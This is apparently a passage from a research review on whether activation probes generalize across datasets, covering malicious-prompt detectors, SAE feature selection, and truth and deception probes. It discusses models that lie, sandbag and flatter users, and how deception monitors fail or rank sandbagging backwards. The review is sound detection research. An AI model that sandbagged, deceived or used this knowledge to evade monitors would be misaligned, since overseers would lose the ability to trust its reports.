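Retention can use all 17 collections because it needs only weights from probes trained on several collections at once, while the stable-correlation filter can't use the 11 single-class collections. High retention means that a feature keeps most of its weight when any one source is left out of training. That weight may come entirely from differences between sources, so high retention doesn't show, as a stable correlation does, that the feature separates malicious from harmless prompts within every source.

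A shortcut needs very little company to survive. Suppose there are five benign collections of equal size, m of them consist of emails, and no malicious prompt is an email. A difference-of-means probe gives "looks like an email" a weight of −m/5. Removing one email collection changes the weight to −(m − 1)/4, so the retention is

r = 5(m − 1) / 4m

This is 0 for one email collection, 0.63 for two, 0.83 for three and 1 for five. The shortcut therefore passes a cut-off of 0.5 with only two email collections. If all the collections share the shortcut, removing any one of them leaves the weight unchanged.

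A feature can also have low retention without being a shortcut. Mosscap accounts for more flagged features than any other collection in Fomin's analysis, and it supplies almost all the password-extraction attacks. Every prompt in it carries the same system message, which contains the password "LIGHTHOUSE". A feature that responds to this word is a shortcut, while one that responds to attempts to extract a secret is part of the concept as Fomin defines it, but both would lose most of their weight without Mosscap. Weight can also move between two features that carry similar information, which lowers the retention of one of them even though the probe still relies on the same property.

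### How many features fail

On Llama-3.1-8B, 14 of the 50 SAE features with the largest weights (28 per cent) had a retention below 0.5. On Gemma-3-27B, 22 of 50 (44 per cent) did. The Llama share depends heavily on the cut-off, falling to 14 per cent at 0.3 and rising to 56 per cent at 0.7. With the cut-off at 0.5, it also rises as more features are counted, from 25 per cent of the top 20 to 43 per cent of the top 200.

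Fomin divides the 14 features into two types by comparing how often each is active on malicious and benign prompts. Eight are "pure" dataset shortcuts, with a malicious-to-benign ratio below 1.5. They do little to separate the classes overall and mainly identify a source, as an email-formatting feature identifies Enron. The other six, called "context-dependent", look like good detectors because they are active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts, but their weight depends on which collections are present. One keeps only 3 per cent of its weight when jayavibhav is missing. A developer who checked only whether features were more common in attacks would miss these six.

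The number of each type depends heavily on the ratio used to separate them. With a ratio of 1.0, 11 of the 14 are context-dependent, and with a ratio of 2.0 only one is.

A rule that flags features whose weights change sign would flag far fewer features than retention does. Of the 200 features with the largest weights, 179 kept the same sign whichever collection was left out. Most shortcuts here weaken without reversing, so the sign rule would miss them, as it missed the background feature in the cow and camel photographs.

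Fomin found that the high-retention features also separated the classes more strongly, carried more information about the label and were active at more consistent rates across sources. That makes them better predictors on this benchmark, but the length feature in the example would also do well on all three measures.

### Removing what the test flags

If the flagged features caused the LODO gap, deleting them should narrow it. On Llama, deleting them barely changed the average AUROC over the mixed collections, which fell from 0.867 to 0.866. These figures come from the detailed results; Fomin's discussion describes the change as one in pooled AUROC. The average includes a gain of 2.8 points on deepset and a loss of 2.4 on jayavibhav. On Gemma, deleting the 22 flagged features raised LODO accuracy by 0.7 points.

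Fomin's explanation, redundancy among the features, is plausible given how easily a classifier can identify the collections. But there are at least two other possible explanations. The deletion may have been too small. If 43 per cent of the top 200 features fail the test, the experiment removed only 14 of about 86. Or some of the 14 may have been useful, like a feature for attempts to extract secrets, and losing them cancelled out the benefit of losing the rest. Redundancy would be much more credible if the collection classifier, retrained after the deletion, still identified the source 96 per cent of the time.

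Fomin concludes that the analysis does not show that shortcuts cause the gap. Removing a feature that fails a reasonable stability test can make almost no difference to the probe.

### Removing the directions that identify a source

A more thorough approach removes whole directions. Fomin projected out the 16 directions in the raw activations that best distinguished the collections, so the probe could no longer use them. LODO accuracy fell by 1.75 points, whereas it should have risen if those directions had contained only shortcuts. Removing 16 random directions changed it by an average of −0.02 points. Removing the distinguishing directions had much larger effects on single collections, with a gain of 21.4 points on LLMail and a loss of 34.4 on InjecAgent.

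The removed subspace also contained 9.2 per cent of the length of the probe's weight vector, compared with 0.4 per cent for a random subspace of the same size. Fomin infers that the directions identifying collections partly overlap with those carrying the safety signal.

When each collection contains only one class, some overlap between the probe and the collection classifier is unavoidable, however good the probe. A direction that measured malicious purpose perfectly would also separate AdvBench from Dolly without error. A method that looks for directions distinguishing the collections could correctly select it, and projecting it out would then remove the concept. The experiment therefore can't show whether the probe detects collection identity or the collection classifier detects malicious purpose.

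*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) proves that if two sources have different proportions of each label, making their representations indistinguishable forces errors on at least one of them. If the representations have the same distribution in both sources, any probe flags the same share f of each. When the true malicious shares are a and b, the error rates are at least |f − a| and |f − b|, which add up to at least |a − b|. For an all-malicious and an all-benign collection, the two error rates add up to 100 per cent, so their average is 50 per cent, no better than a coin flip.

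*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) goes further and calls algorithms that combine such invariance with low training error "fundamentally flawed" when label proportions differ between sources. The objection applies to methods that remove all information about the source. Matching prompts only within the same class, malicious or harmless, avoids this problem but again requires both classes in each collection.

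Domain-adversarial training is one method meant to hide which collection a prompt came from. It learns a representation from which a second classifier cannot tell the collections apart. Fomin tried it along with several simpler remedies, most of which change each prompt's weight in training.

| Remedy | Change in LODO accuracy, points |
|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | +0.4 |
| Projecting out 16 source-identifying directions | −1.75 |
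| Weighting prompts by 1 / collection size | −1.0 |
| Weighting prompts by 1 / √(collection size) | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing the classes within each collection | 0.0 |
| Deleting flagged SAE features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None of these methods comes close to closing the gap. The gain from domain-adversarial training was unstable, and accuracy on Mosscap fell by 9 points. Fomin tuned the methods only moderately, so better settings may exist. But reweighting cannot add examples that the data lacks, such as malicious Enron emails or harmless AdvBench requests.

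### A better LODO score without a clearer concept

LODO scores did rise when David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify the message as malicious or benign, and read the activation at the end of that instruction. They compared the attacks in each of nine collections with a shared pool of harmless prompts, so they could compute an AUROC even for all-malicious collections. The average AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.898 to 0.936.

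This gain did not depend on the labels "malicious" and "benign". An instruction to classify the message as "A" or "B", with neither explained, reached 0.934. Naming the real classes did help at a strict threshold that allows only 1 per cent false alarms. David and Fomin say they improved the readout's transfer and do not claim to have verified that it measures harmfulness. Feature-selection methods that aim directly at transfer have the same limitation, because a higher score on new collections supports claim (a) of a certificate but does not settle claim (b).

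### What 17 passes would certify

Suppose a developer counts a collection as a pass if LODO accuracy is at least 90 per cent, and a probe passes on all 17. Let p be the share of future collections on which it would fail. The chance of 17 passes in a row is (1 − p)¹⁷, which drops to 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/17) ≈ 0.16

Even if the probe passes on all 17 collections, its failure rate on new collections could be as high as about one in six, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. One failure among the 17 would raise this upper bound to about 25 per cent. The developer would need 59 passes with no failures to get the bound below 5 per cent, and 299 to get it below 1 per cent. More prompts per collection would make each pass or fail more certain but would not change these numbers, because they depend on how many collections are tested.

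By the 90 per cent standard, Fomin's main probe passes on seven collections and fails on ten. Four of the seven passes are on all-benign collections.

The bound also holds only if the 17 are a random sample of the collections on which the probe will be used. Benchmark builders instead take what is publicly available, and related collections such as AdvBench and HarmBench provide less evidence than two independent ones. The 17 results are also not fully independent, because any two of the probes share 15 training collections. A developer could avoid this overlap by training one probe, fixing it, and testing it on new collections that played no part in its design.

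Random sampling of sources is harder to arrange. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that assumptions linking training domains to future ones can't be tested. For a security monitor, the assumption that sources are sampled randomly is probably false, because attackers choose what to send and can look for sources on which the probe fails.

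## Other ways of selecting features for a probe

Deleting the features with low coefficient retention hardly changed how well Fomin's probe performed on new collections. A developer can also choose features without measuring their stability. The simplest method is to limit the probe to a few features.

### Using only a few features

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) give a theoretical argument for this in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They prove that a classifier that depends on few features will generalize to new data if the training data and new data overlap enough on the features that determine the label and the features that the classifier uses, however much they differ on other features. In the email example, the features that must overlap are purpose and format. The training data contains no malicious emails, so the condition fails in the case that matters most. A probe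 that used only format would also be as sparse as one that used only purpose.

SAEs can fail on new combinations of concepts even without a shortcut. In a toy case with three concepts, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) trains SAEs on data where the first concept appears with the second, and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. Even SAEs trained with the correct codes fail to reconstruct the missing pair.

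Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, expected probes on a few SAE features to transfer better than ordinary linear probes. They trained both kinds on Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful intent, then tested them on new datasets and new jailbreaks. The ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. Probes on about 20 SAE features fitted the training data but did clearly worse on the new data.

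Formatting shortcuts are unlikely to explain much of this gap, because the team removed the ones it found, such as questions appearing only in the harmless prompts, before training. Information lost in the SAE's reconstruction explains some of the gap. When the team trained an ordinary linear probe on the reconstructed activations, the AUROC fell by about 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.04 to 0.05 on new data.

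Other comparisons favour raw activations or find little difference. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tests probes on 113 datasets and finds no overall benefit from SAE features, which often do worse than logistic regression on altered data. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) finds no clear benefit from SAE features for detecting several kinds of lie. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) improves transfer by changing how the SAE is trained, but probes on raw activations still do better.

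### Searching for components that transfer

Yoo and Skapars used principal components instead. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, they trained deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 231 role-play responses, 172 of them deceptive, and tested them on three other datasets:

- **Insider Trading Report:** the model acts as a trader and decides whether to admit that it used inside information.
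- **Insider Trading Confirm:** the model has already hidden this and faces a direct question about it.
- **Sandbagging:** the model has instructions to underperform deliberately on some tasks.

An ordinary probe had AUROCs of 0.706, 0.874 and 0.606 on these datasets. The activations contained enough information to do much better, since probes trained on the target datasets reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869 using only the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations.

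Yoo and Skapars used a greedy search to find components that transfer. The search starts with no components and repeatedly adds whichever of the 100 most improves the AUROC on the target dataset, stopping when no addition improves it by more than 0.001. The probe's weights always come from the role-play data. The search chose an average of 15, 8 and 14 components for the three targets, and the resulting probes came within 0.01 of the target-trained probe's AUROC on Insider Trading Report and within 0.04 on Sandbagging.

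Simpler rules for choosing components did not work. Taking those with the largest weights in the role-play probe gave about the same results as using the full activations. Only two of the 15 components with the largest weights are in any of the sets that the greedy search chose.

Choosing components by their weights in a target-trained probe worked well on Insider Trading Report but did worse than chance on Sandbagging. This is probably because a component can separate honest from deceptive responses in both datasets but in opposite directions. Since the final weights come from role-play, such a component pushes the Sandbagging scores the wrong way. The greedy search avoids these components because it tests the role-play weights on the target. In this respect, it is a little like a sign rule that uses the target as a second environment.

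The greedy search shows that a few components can support transfer, but it can't certify a probe in advance. It makes every choice using labelled examples of the new kind of deception, and a developer who has those could train on them directly. Yoo and Skapars evaluated each set on target examples that the search had not used, but these came from the same dataset as the ones it had used. They also used target labels to decide how many components to keep in the two weight rankings, and took layer 15 from an earlier comparison of transfer between domains.

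No component appears in all three final sets, and the two insider-trading sets have none in common. If the search were finding deception itself, it should choose similar components for each target. Some of this variation may be arbitrary, because several sets may work about equally well. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) describes a similar problem with L1 penalties, which select arbitrarily among correlated features. If several sets do work about equally well, good transfer would not be a reason to identify any one of them with the concept.

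### Choosing features by their descriptions

Yoo and Skapars also tried a method that needs no target labels. For each component, they showed GPT-5-mini the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. They asked it to describe the contrast and rate from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere, giving low ratings to surface cues. They ran this twice. No component scored above 6, so they kept the 19 that scored 6 both times.

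| How the components were chosen | Use of target labels | AUROC, Insider Trading Report | AUROC, Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection (full activations) | none | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5-mini's ratings | none | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Greedy search | choosing components | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Top 100, with a target-trained probe | fitting weights | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The ratings closed 78 per cent of the gap between the ordinary probe and the greedy search on Insider Trading Report, and 25 per cent on Sandbagging. Insider Trading Confirm left little room for improvement. A developer could use this method before seeing any new data, though an AUROC of 0.662 is still poor.

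Better transfer doesn't show that the 19 components measure deception, because they may measure denial instead. Several of the highly rated ones contrast denial or hedging with admission or detail, and GPT-5-mini's output included the caveat that truthful people also deny things. Denial tends to coincide with deception in Insider Trading Report, where the honest response is to admit using inside information. In Sandbagging, the deception is deliberate underperformance, which may be why the gain was smaller there.

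Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argues that selecting features by their meaning is a fairer test of interpretability than limiting their number. Marks helped develop an earlier version of this approach in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). The task was to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a stable-correlation filter could not help.

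The resulting classifier was 61.9 per cent accurate on balanced data. The researchers inspected the 67 SAE features that contributed most to its decisions and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. Deleting those 55 raised accuracy to 88.5 per cent, and retraining raised it to 93.1 per cent, about the same as a classifier trained on balanced data.

However, the task turned out to be easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports 93.7 per cent accuracy from an ordinary probe trained on the biographies with pronouns and gendered titles deleted. Marks agrees that this result makes SHIFT less likely to succeed on harder tasks, but still sees a use for it where no data can separate the shortcut from the concept.

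Kantamneni and colleagues tried selecting features by description for three eight-feature SAE probes that did badly on altered data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the features, and OpenAI's o1 ranked them by relevance to the task. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC by 0.024 for detecting the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 for a logical-entailment task. On the third task, identifying politicians among historical figures, the AUROC apparently fell by 0.077. The researchers call this an increase in the main text, but they also conclude there that the task needs all eight features, and they count it as a failure in the appendix.

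These gains are small compared with the drops in performance they were meant to reverse. The altered data for the "living room" task was in French. The top-ranked feature had an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French, so the eight-feature probe must have scored about 0.62 in French. Pruning recovered only 0.02 of a drop of nearly 0.4. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that shortcuts were not the main reason for the failure.

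The descriptions were also unreliable. The feature that o1 ranked last, described as detecting laboratory equipment, had the highest AUROC of the eight in French, at 0.648. Its lead over 0.640 means little with 300 test examples, but a feature for laboratory equipment should score closer to chance. The description may be wrong, or the French test set may contain a shortcut. In another task, a feature described as "names of researchers and scientific authors" detected Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, and a developer who relied on the description would have deleted it.

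### Features that respond only in some contexts

The "living room" feature failed because it did not respond to the French phrase. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated "living room" into 15 languages, the feature was more active on the English phrase than on any of the translations. The feature is context-limited, meaning it is about the concept but responds to it only in some contexts.

By contrast, one feature in the same study was a shortcut. It responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation, but it could tell AI-written text from human text with an AUROC of 0.82 because the AI texts in that dataset more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space.

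A stable-correlation filter can't distinguish these two kinds of feature. Suppose collections A and B each contain 100 malicious and 100 benign prompts. Many attackers in A ask openly for weapons instructions, while those in B usually hide their requests inside emails. One feature responds to these open requests, and the other to role-play format.

| Feature | Active in A | Active in B | Correlation in A | Correlation in B |
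|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weapons request (context-limited) | 80 malicious, 0 benign | 4 malicious, 0 benign | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Role-play format (shortcut) | 80 malicious, 0 benign | 50 malicious, 36 benign | 0.82 | 0.14 |

A range rule rejects both features and a sign rule keeps both, even though the features make different errors. The weapons feature misses most attacks in B but raises no false alarms, while 42 per cent of the prompts that activate the role-play feature in B are benign. A developer can check for false alarms by looking only at the prompts that activate a feature. But only four prompts in B activate the weapons feature, which is a small sample. Even if only 47 per cent of the prompts that activated it were malicious, there would be about a one in 20 chance that all four were.

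Strict invariance has the same drawback in theory. *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (2023) proves that, in a linear model with independent features, invariant risk minimization gives zero weight to every feature whose relation to the label varies. The paper proposes treating invariance as a matter of degree instead.

Rejecting context-limited features can remove the concept. If an SAE has one feature for "living room" in English and another for the French phrase, each will predict the label in only one language. A range rule would drop both, although a probe that used them together would work in both languages.

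The concept of an answerable question may be spread over several features in this way. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) looked for SAE features in Gemma 2 that distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. In SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, a question is answerable if the passage contains the answer. In the paper's equation dataset, a question is answerable if every variable has a value, and in its celebrity dataset, if the person named is a real celebrity rather than someone with a made-up name.

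One study selected SAE features by their accuracy on 2,000 SQuAD examples, then tested them on four other datasets. The results varied widely, as did those of ordinary linear probes. But a separate search on each dataset found a feature with more than 80 per cent accuracy. Chance can't explain this, because the best of 131,072 unrelated features would reach only about 60 per cent on the smallest dataset, which has 484 examples. For several datasets, the best features were not among those selected on SQuAD, so the standard selection procedure had missed good features that were already in the SAE.

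These results don't show that a single feature detects answerability everywhere, because a separate feature for each kind of unanswerable question would produce the same results. Combining several features selected on SQuAD improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on other data, as we should expect if they all respond to the kind of unanswerable question found in SQuAD.

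High accuracy is also weak evidence of what a feature represents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that the best single features from "frozen" SAEs, which serve as random baselines, can predict concepts about as well as those from fully trained SAEs.

Selecting features on more varied data may help. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) fits a small subspace that indicates whether a model's answer is correct. Fitting it on several datasets instead of one raised the AUROC by 23 to 42 points on two question-answering datasets for three instruction-tuned models, but by at most about 5 points for GPT-2 models.

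A feature whose description matches the concept can also be inactive when the concept is present. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had language models play a game in which lying about their role helped them win. SAE features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" were inactive during most of the lies the researchers examined, while one labelled "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active. The samples were small, and the researchers call the findings preliminary.

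The silent features may respond to the model's own deception but only in some contexts, or they may respond to deception as a topic. An honest summary of a novel about betrayal could help separate these explanations, since only a feature for the topic should respond to it.

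## Truth and deception probes moved between collections

Truth is probably the concept that researchers have most often probed in one collection and tested in another. Some truth and deception probes rank the examples in new collections almost perfectly, and others rank them backwards. Experiments contradict each of the two conclusions that people often draw from such results: that if a probe fails to transfer, the model has no general representation of truth, and that if it transfers well, the probe has found one.

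### Negation and plausible text

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann soon found that these probes failed on statements containing "not", as Marks and Tegmark recount.

A truth probe may instead detect plausibility, since a language model learns to predict text and most true statements about where cities are located are also likely text. Adding "not" to the statements reverses this relation, and also reverses the relation between truth and how closely the city and country are associated. Marks and Tegmark measured how the truth of a statement correlates with the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives it.

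| Collection | Correlation of truth with log-probability |
|---|---|
| City locations | 0.85 |
| Spanish-English translations | 0.95 |
| City locations, negated | −0.63 |
| Spanish-English translations, negated | −0.89 |

A sign rule applied to only the two affirmative collections would accept plausibility as a measure of truth. Adding either negated collection would be enough for the rule to reject plausibility.

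Marks and Tegmark also built a collection called "likely" to test how well a probe for plausibility alone would classify true and false statements. It has 10,000 pieces of non-factual text, each ending in either the most probable next token or the hundredth most probable. A probe trained on it did well on some collections, including the Spanish translations, but worse than chance on others, especially where true statements tend to be improbable. Probes trained on true and false statements transferred much better, so they detected more than plausibility. But all the statements were simple and uncontroversial, so Marks and Tegmark say they cannot separate truth from closely related properties such as "commonly believed".

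Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed an explanation of the negation failures in 2024. According to Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, they traced the failures to a two-dimensional truth subspace. *Beyond Liars' Bench* describes its two directions as truth and polarity, where polarity is whether a statement is affirmative or negated. In a simple version of this account, let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then

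t·g + t·p·q

where g is a general truth direction and q is a direction whose meaning flips with negation. On affirmative statements, the average true activation differs from the average false one by 2(g + q), so that is the direction of a difference-of-means probe. On negated statements, truth contributes

2t(‖g‖² − ‖q‖²)

to its score. The probe transfers if g is longer than q, drops to chance if they are equally long, and ranks negated statements backwards if q is longer. If the training data contains equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, q cancels out and the probe points along g.

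Marks and Tegmark's plots fit this picture. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separate along one direction, and "x is smaller than y" statements separate along the opposite direction. In the 70B model, both types separate along the same direction. In the 13B model, city statements and their negations separate in opposite directions in early layers, then at right angles, and finally along a common direction in later layers. In the formula, g grows relative to q with model size and depth.

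Probes also transferred better when the training data included statements with the opposite relation. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements improved average accuracy on collections about other subjects. In the two larger models, probes trained on both were more than 95 per cent accurate on the Spanish translations, although all the training statements were about numbers.

### Forty datasets instead of one

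Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) greatly extended the same idea in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They first tested a probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a popular truthfulness benchmark. It was 82 per cent accurate on new TruthfulQA examples but averaged 54 per cent across eight other datasets, where guessing would score 50.

They then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task, such as reading comprehension and sentiment classification. They tested the probes on datasets from three other kinds of task, which is a stricter test than leaving out one dataset at a time. On LLaMA-2-7B-chat, average accuracy was about 70 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for asking the model whether the answer was correct. On Mistral-7B, the better of two probes reached 77 per cent. Training on ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as training on 800, so the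 variety of datasets mattered far more than the number of examples in each, as we would expect from the theory of invariant features.

Liu and colleagues see this as support for a single truthfulness direction shared by many tasks, but some of their datasets were also built the same way. For many tasks that require free text, such as the trivia questions in TriviaQA, the correct answer came from the original dataset and GPT-4-turbo wrote the false one. GPT-4's phrasing therefore probably marks false answers in both the training and test collections, and a probe that recognised it would transfer between them. The results on XSum, a dataset of news summaries, also suggest strong cues specific to that dataset. Logistic regression was 66 per cent accurate there after training on other summaries, but 90 per cent accurate when the training data included XSum.

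### When a probe fails but a direction exists

Ying and colleagues ran a broader test on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They collected five kinds of statements: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional (facts about the world of a story) and ethical. They added existing tests of deception and two new collections of lies.

- **Sycophantic lies.** The model first answers a science question on its own. It then sees the question again, with a biography of an expert user who prefers a particular answer. It counts as lying if it abandons its original answer to agree with the user. In the honest examples, the user prefers the answer that the model gave originally.
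- **Expectation-inverted lies.** The prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. A false statement is now what the user expects, so it counts as honest, and a true one counts as a lie.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own collection. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of statement also transferred well to the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the two collections of lies. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements. However, a single linear probe trained on all the collections did well on every one of them, so one direction works for all of them, although the narrower probes did not find it. The poor transfer therefore doesn't show that the model represents sycophantic lies and factual errors in unrelated ways.

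However, a joint probe can succeed even if the collections share no common direction. Suppose the model marks factual errors along a direction u and sycophantic lies along a perpendicular direction v. A probe along either direction is at chance on the other kind of falsehood, but a probe along u + v detects both. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility to explain why steering Llama-3.1-8B along the general direction reduced its preference for correct answers, while steering it along most of the narrower directions slightly increased that preference. The joint probe's test examples also came from collections it had trained on, so its success is little evidence that it would detect a new kind of lie.

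The general direction is not unique either. Ying and colleagues trained a joint probe, deleted its direction from the activations, trained another, and repeated the process. The first direction was between 85 and 100 per cent accurate, depending on the collection, and the next four, all perpendicular to it and to one another, were also accurate across collections. After removing these and several directions shared by only some collections, they still found directions that worked in one collection and were close to chance in the others. Accuracy across collections is therefore not enough to identify one direction as the truth direction.

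They could also explain almost all of the variation in transfer by comparing the probes' weights. For probes A and B, they computed

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test collection. This measure accounted for 98 per cent of the variance in AUROC across pairs of collections, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. It is less mysterious than it looks, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test collection. If probe B ranks that collection almost perfectly, a probe whose scores correlate strongly with B's will usually rank it well too. The measure can't forecast how a probe will do on an unlabelled collection, because a developer needs labels from that collection to train B.

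Transfer also depends on the version of the model. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of statement (all but the ethical ones) scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama's 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, which were trained only to predict text. In the chat versions, they scored 0.59 and 0.62. A developer would therefore have to retest a certified probe after any further training of the model.

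*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Sachin Kumar, 2026) makes a stronger case for blaming the training data. Kumar tested deception probes on Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when the style of the text changed. On the largest model they fell to chance, according to a summary in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026). Adding examples in several styles to the training data raised the average AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles the probe had not seen. Unlike the joint probe's success, this improvement carried over to unseen conditions. But it addressed changes of style, and probes also failed to transfer between kinds of deception.

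Sachin Kumar rejects the hypothesis that deception lies along a single direction, because probes limited to one dimension of the activations scored only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with five or more dimensions recovered the signal. But a linear probe that combines five dimensions still has one weight vector and so reads one direction. The result therefore does not rule out a general direction of the kind a linear probe uses.

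### Role-play probes that rank sandbagging backwards

When a probe scores far below 0.5, its direction is related to the label but has the wrong sign. The clearest case uses data from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They trained deception probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, some on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions and others on simple role-play scenarios, and reported AUROCs above 0.96 on tests that included insider trading and sandbagging.

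In August 2026, an independent experimenter took the large model's responses from three of these datasets and fed them to five smaller models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, they trained one probe per dataset and tested it on the other two. On new examples from the same dataset, each model's average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Across the 30 tests on a different dataset, the average AUROC was 0.468.

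The role-play probes did worst on sandbagging. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.157 to 0.273, so in all five models they usually gave honest responses higher deception scores than deceptive ones. Reversing the sign of the scores would give AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.84, but a developer would need labelled sandbagging examples to know to do this.

The subject of the questions may be part of the reason. In the sandbagging data, most deceptive responses are to questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and most honest ones are to questions from MMLU, a general exam. A score based only on which test a question came from separates deceptive from honest responses with an AUROC of 0.946. This difference in source could also explain why even the 1-billion-parameter model's probe was almost perfect on new sandbagging examples.

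The reversal also depends on which tokens the probe reads. In a follow-up on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the experimenter replaced every sandbagging response with a fixed sentence stating the chosen answer.

| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original responses | AUROC, fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The same change of wording improved one probe's performance but worsened the other's. The original responses were free-form dialogue in the role-play data and structured multiple-choice answers in the sandbagging data, so averaging over whole responses mixes in many differences besides deception.

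These results do not contradict Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who used a much larger model and scored responses differently. The small models were also reading deceptions written by another model, so it isn't clear that they had any deceptive intent to detect. The experiment shows that the role-play direction does not work for all three datasets, but the small models could still have another direction that does, because nobody trained a probe on all three together.

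### Many facts, one instruction

A developer who relies on varied training data needs to know what to vary. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied probes trained on instruction pairs. Each factual statement appears twice, once after a prompt to be honest and once after a prompt to be deceptive, and the label records which prompt preceded it. The probe's input excludes the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe cannot simply learn whether the statement is true.

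They trained 2,000 of these probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the wording of the instruction pair, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens. They then repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows what percentage of the variance in performance each choice explained.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| Layer | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Set of facts | 2.5 | 4.5 |
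| Tokens | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If all 12 sets of facts used the same instruction pair, they would behave almost like a single environment, even though a developer could easily treat them as 12 prompt collections. A filter that compared them would then classify nearly everything as stable.

The best instruction pair depended on the kind of deception. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, the standard pair gave an AUROC of 0.374, while a pair about dishonesty under pressure gave 0.697. Over ten datasets, the standard pair averaged 0.689 and the best single pair averaged 0.721. Picking the best pair for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797, which is optimistic because it uses the best of 23 attempts on each dataset. Probes trained on the test datasets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations contained much more information than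 any instruction pair extracted.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive, because the facts hardly affect the probes' output. The probes could also be detecting the instruction itself, since the training label records which instruction the prompt contains. Testing them on a model that decides to deceive without being instructed to would distinguish between the two explanations.

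Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, ran a test close to this one on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Cooney also ran ordinary tests, where a prompt induces the lie, on 31 models with up to a trillion parameters, and lie detectors worked better on the more capable ones. On the 13 trained models, every detector based on activations or output probabilities performed much worse. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

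### Transfer without truth

Successful transfer can be just as misleading. *Rift* (2026) trains a probe on a small Qwen model's honest and false answers about one subject (geography, science or history) and tests it on the other two. The AUROC is 1.0 in every test. But each subject has only 12 facts, and all three share a template for producing lies. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

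von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, show how a rival like this can hide behind good results. They gave Llama 3.3 70B prompts such as "You are a staunch flat-earther" and collected its false answers to factual questions. They paired these with the true answers that the model gave as an ordinary assistant. Most of the eight earlier probes they tested had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94, which looks like successful transfer to a new kind of falsehood.

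However, a probe could predict the label from the system prompt alone, because every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt. The researchers therefore put the true and false answers after the same persona prompt and measured the AUROC again. They also wrote a test of whether the probes detect compliance with instructions. One example is a request for 7 + 6 in square brackets, with the answers "(13)", which is correct but in round brackets, and "[11]", which is incorrect but in square brackets.

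| Probe | Own prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, instruction pair | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
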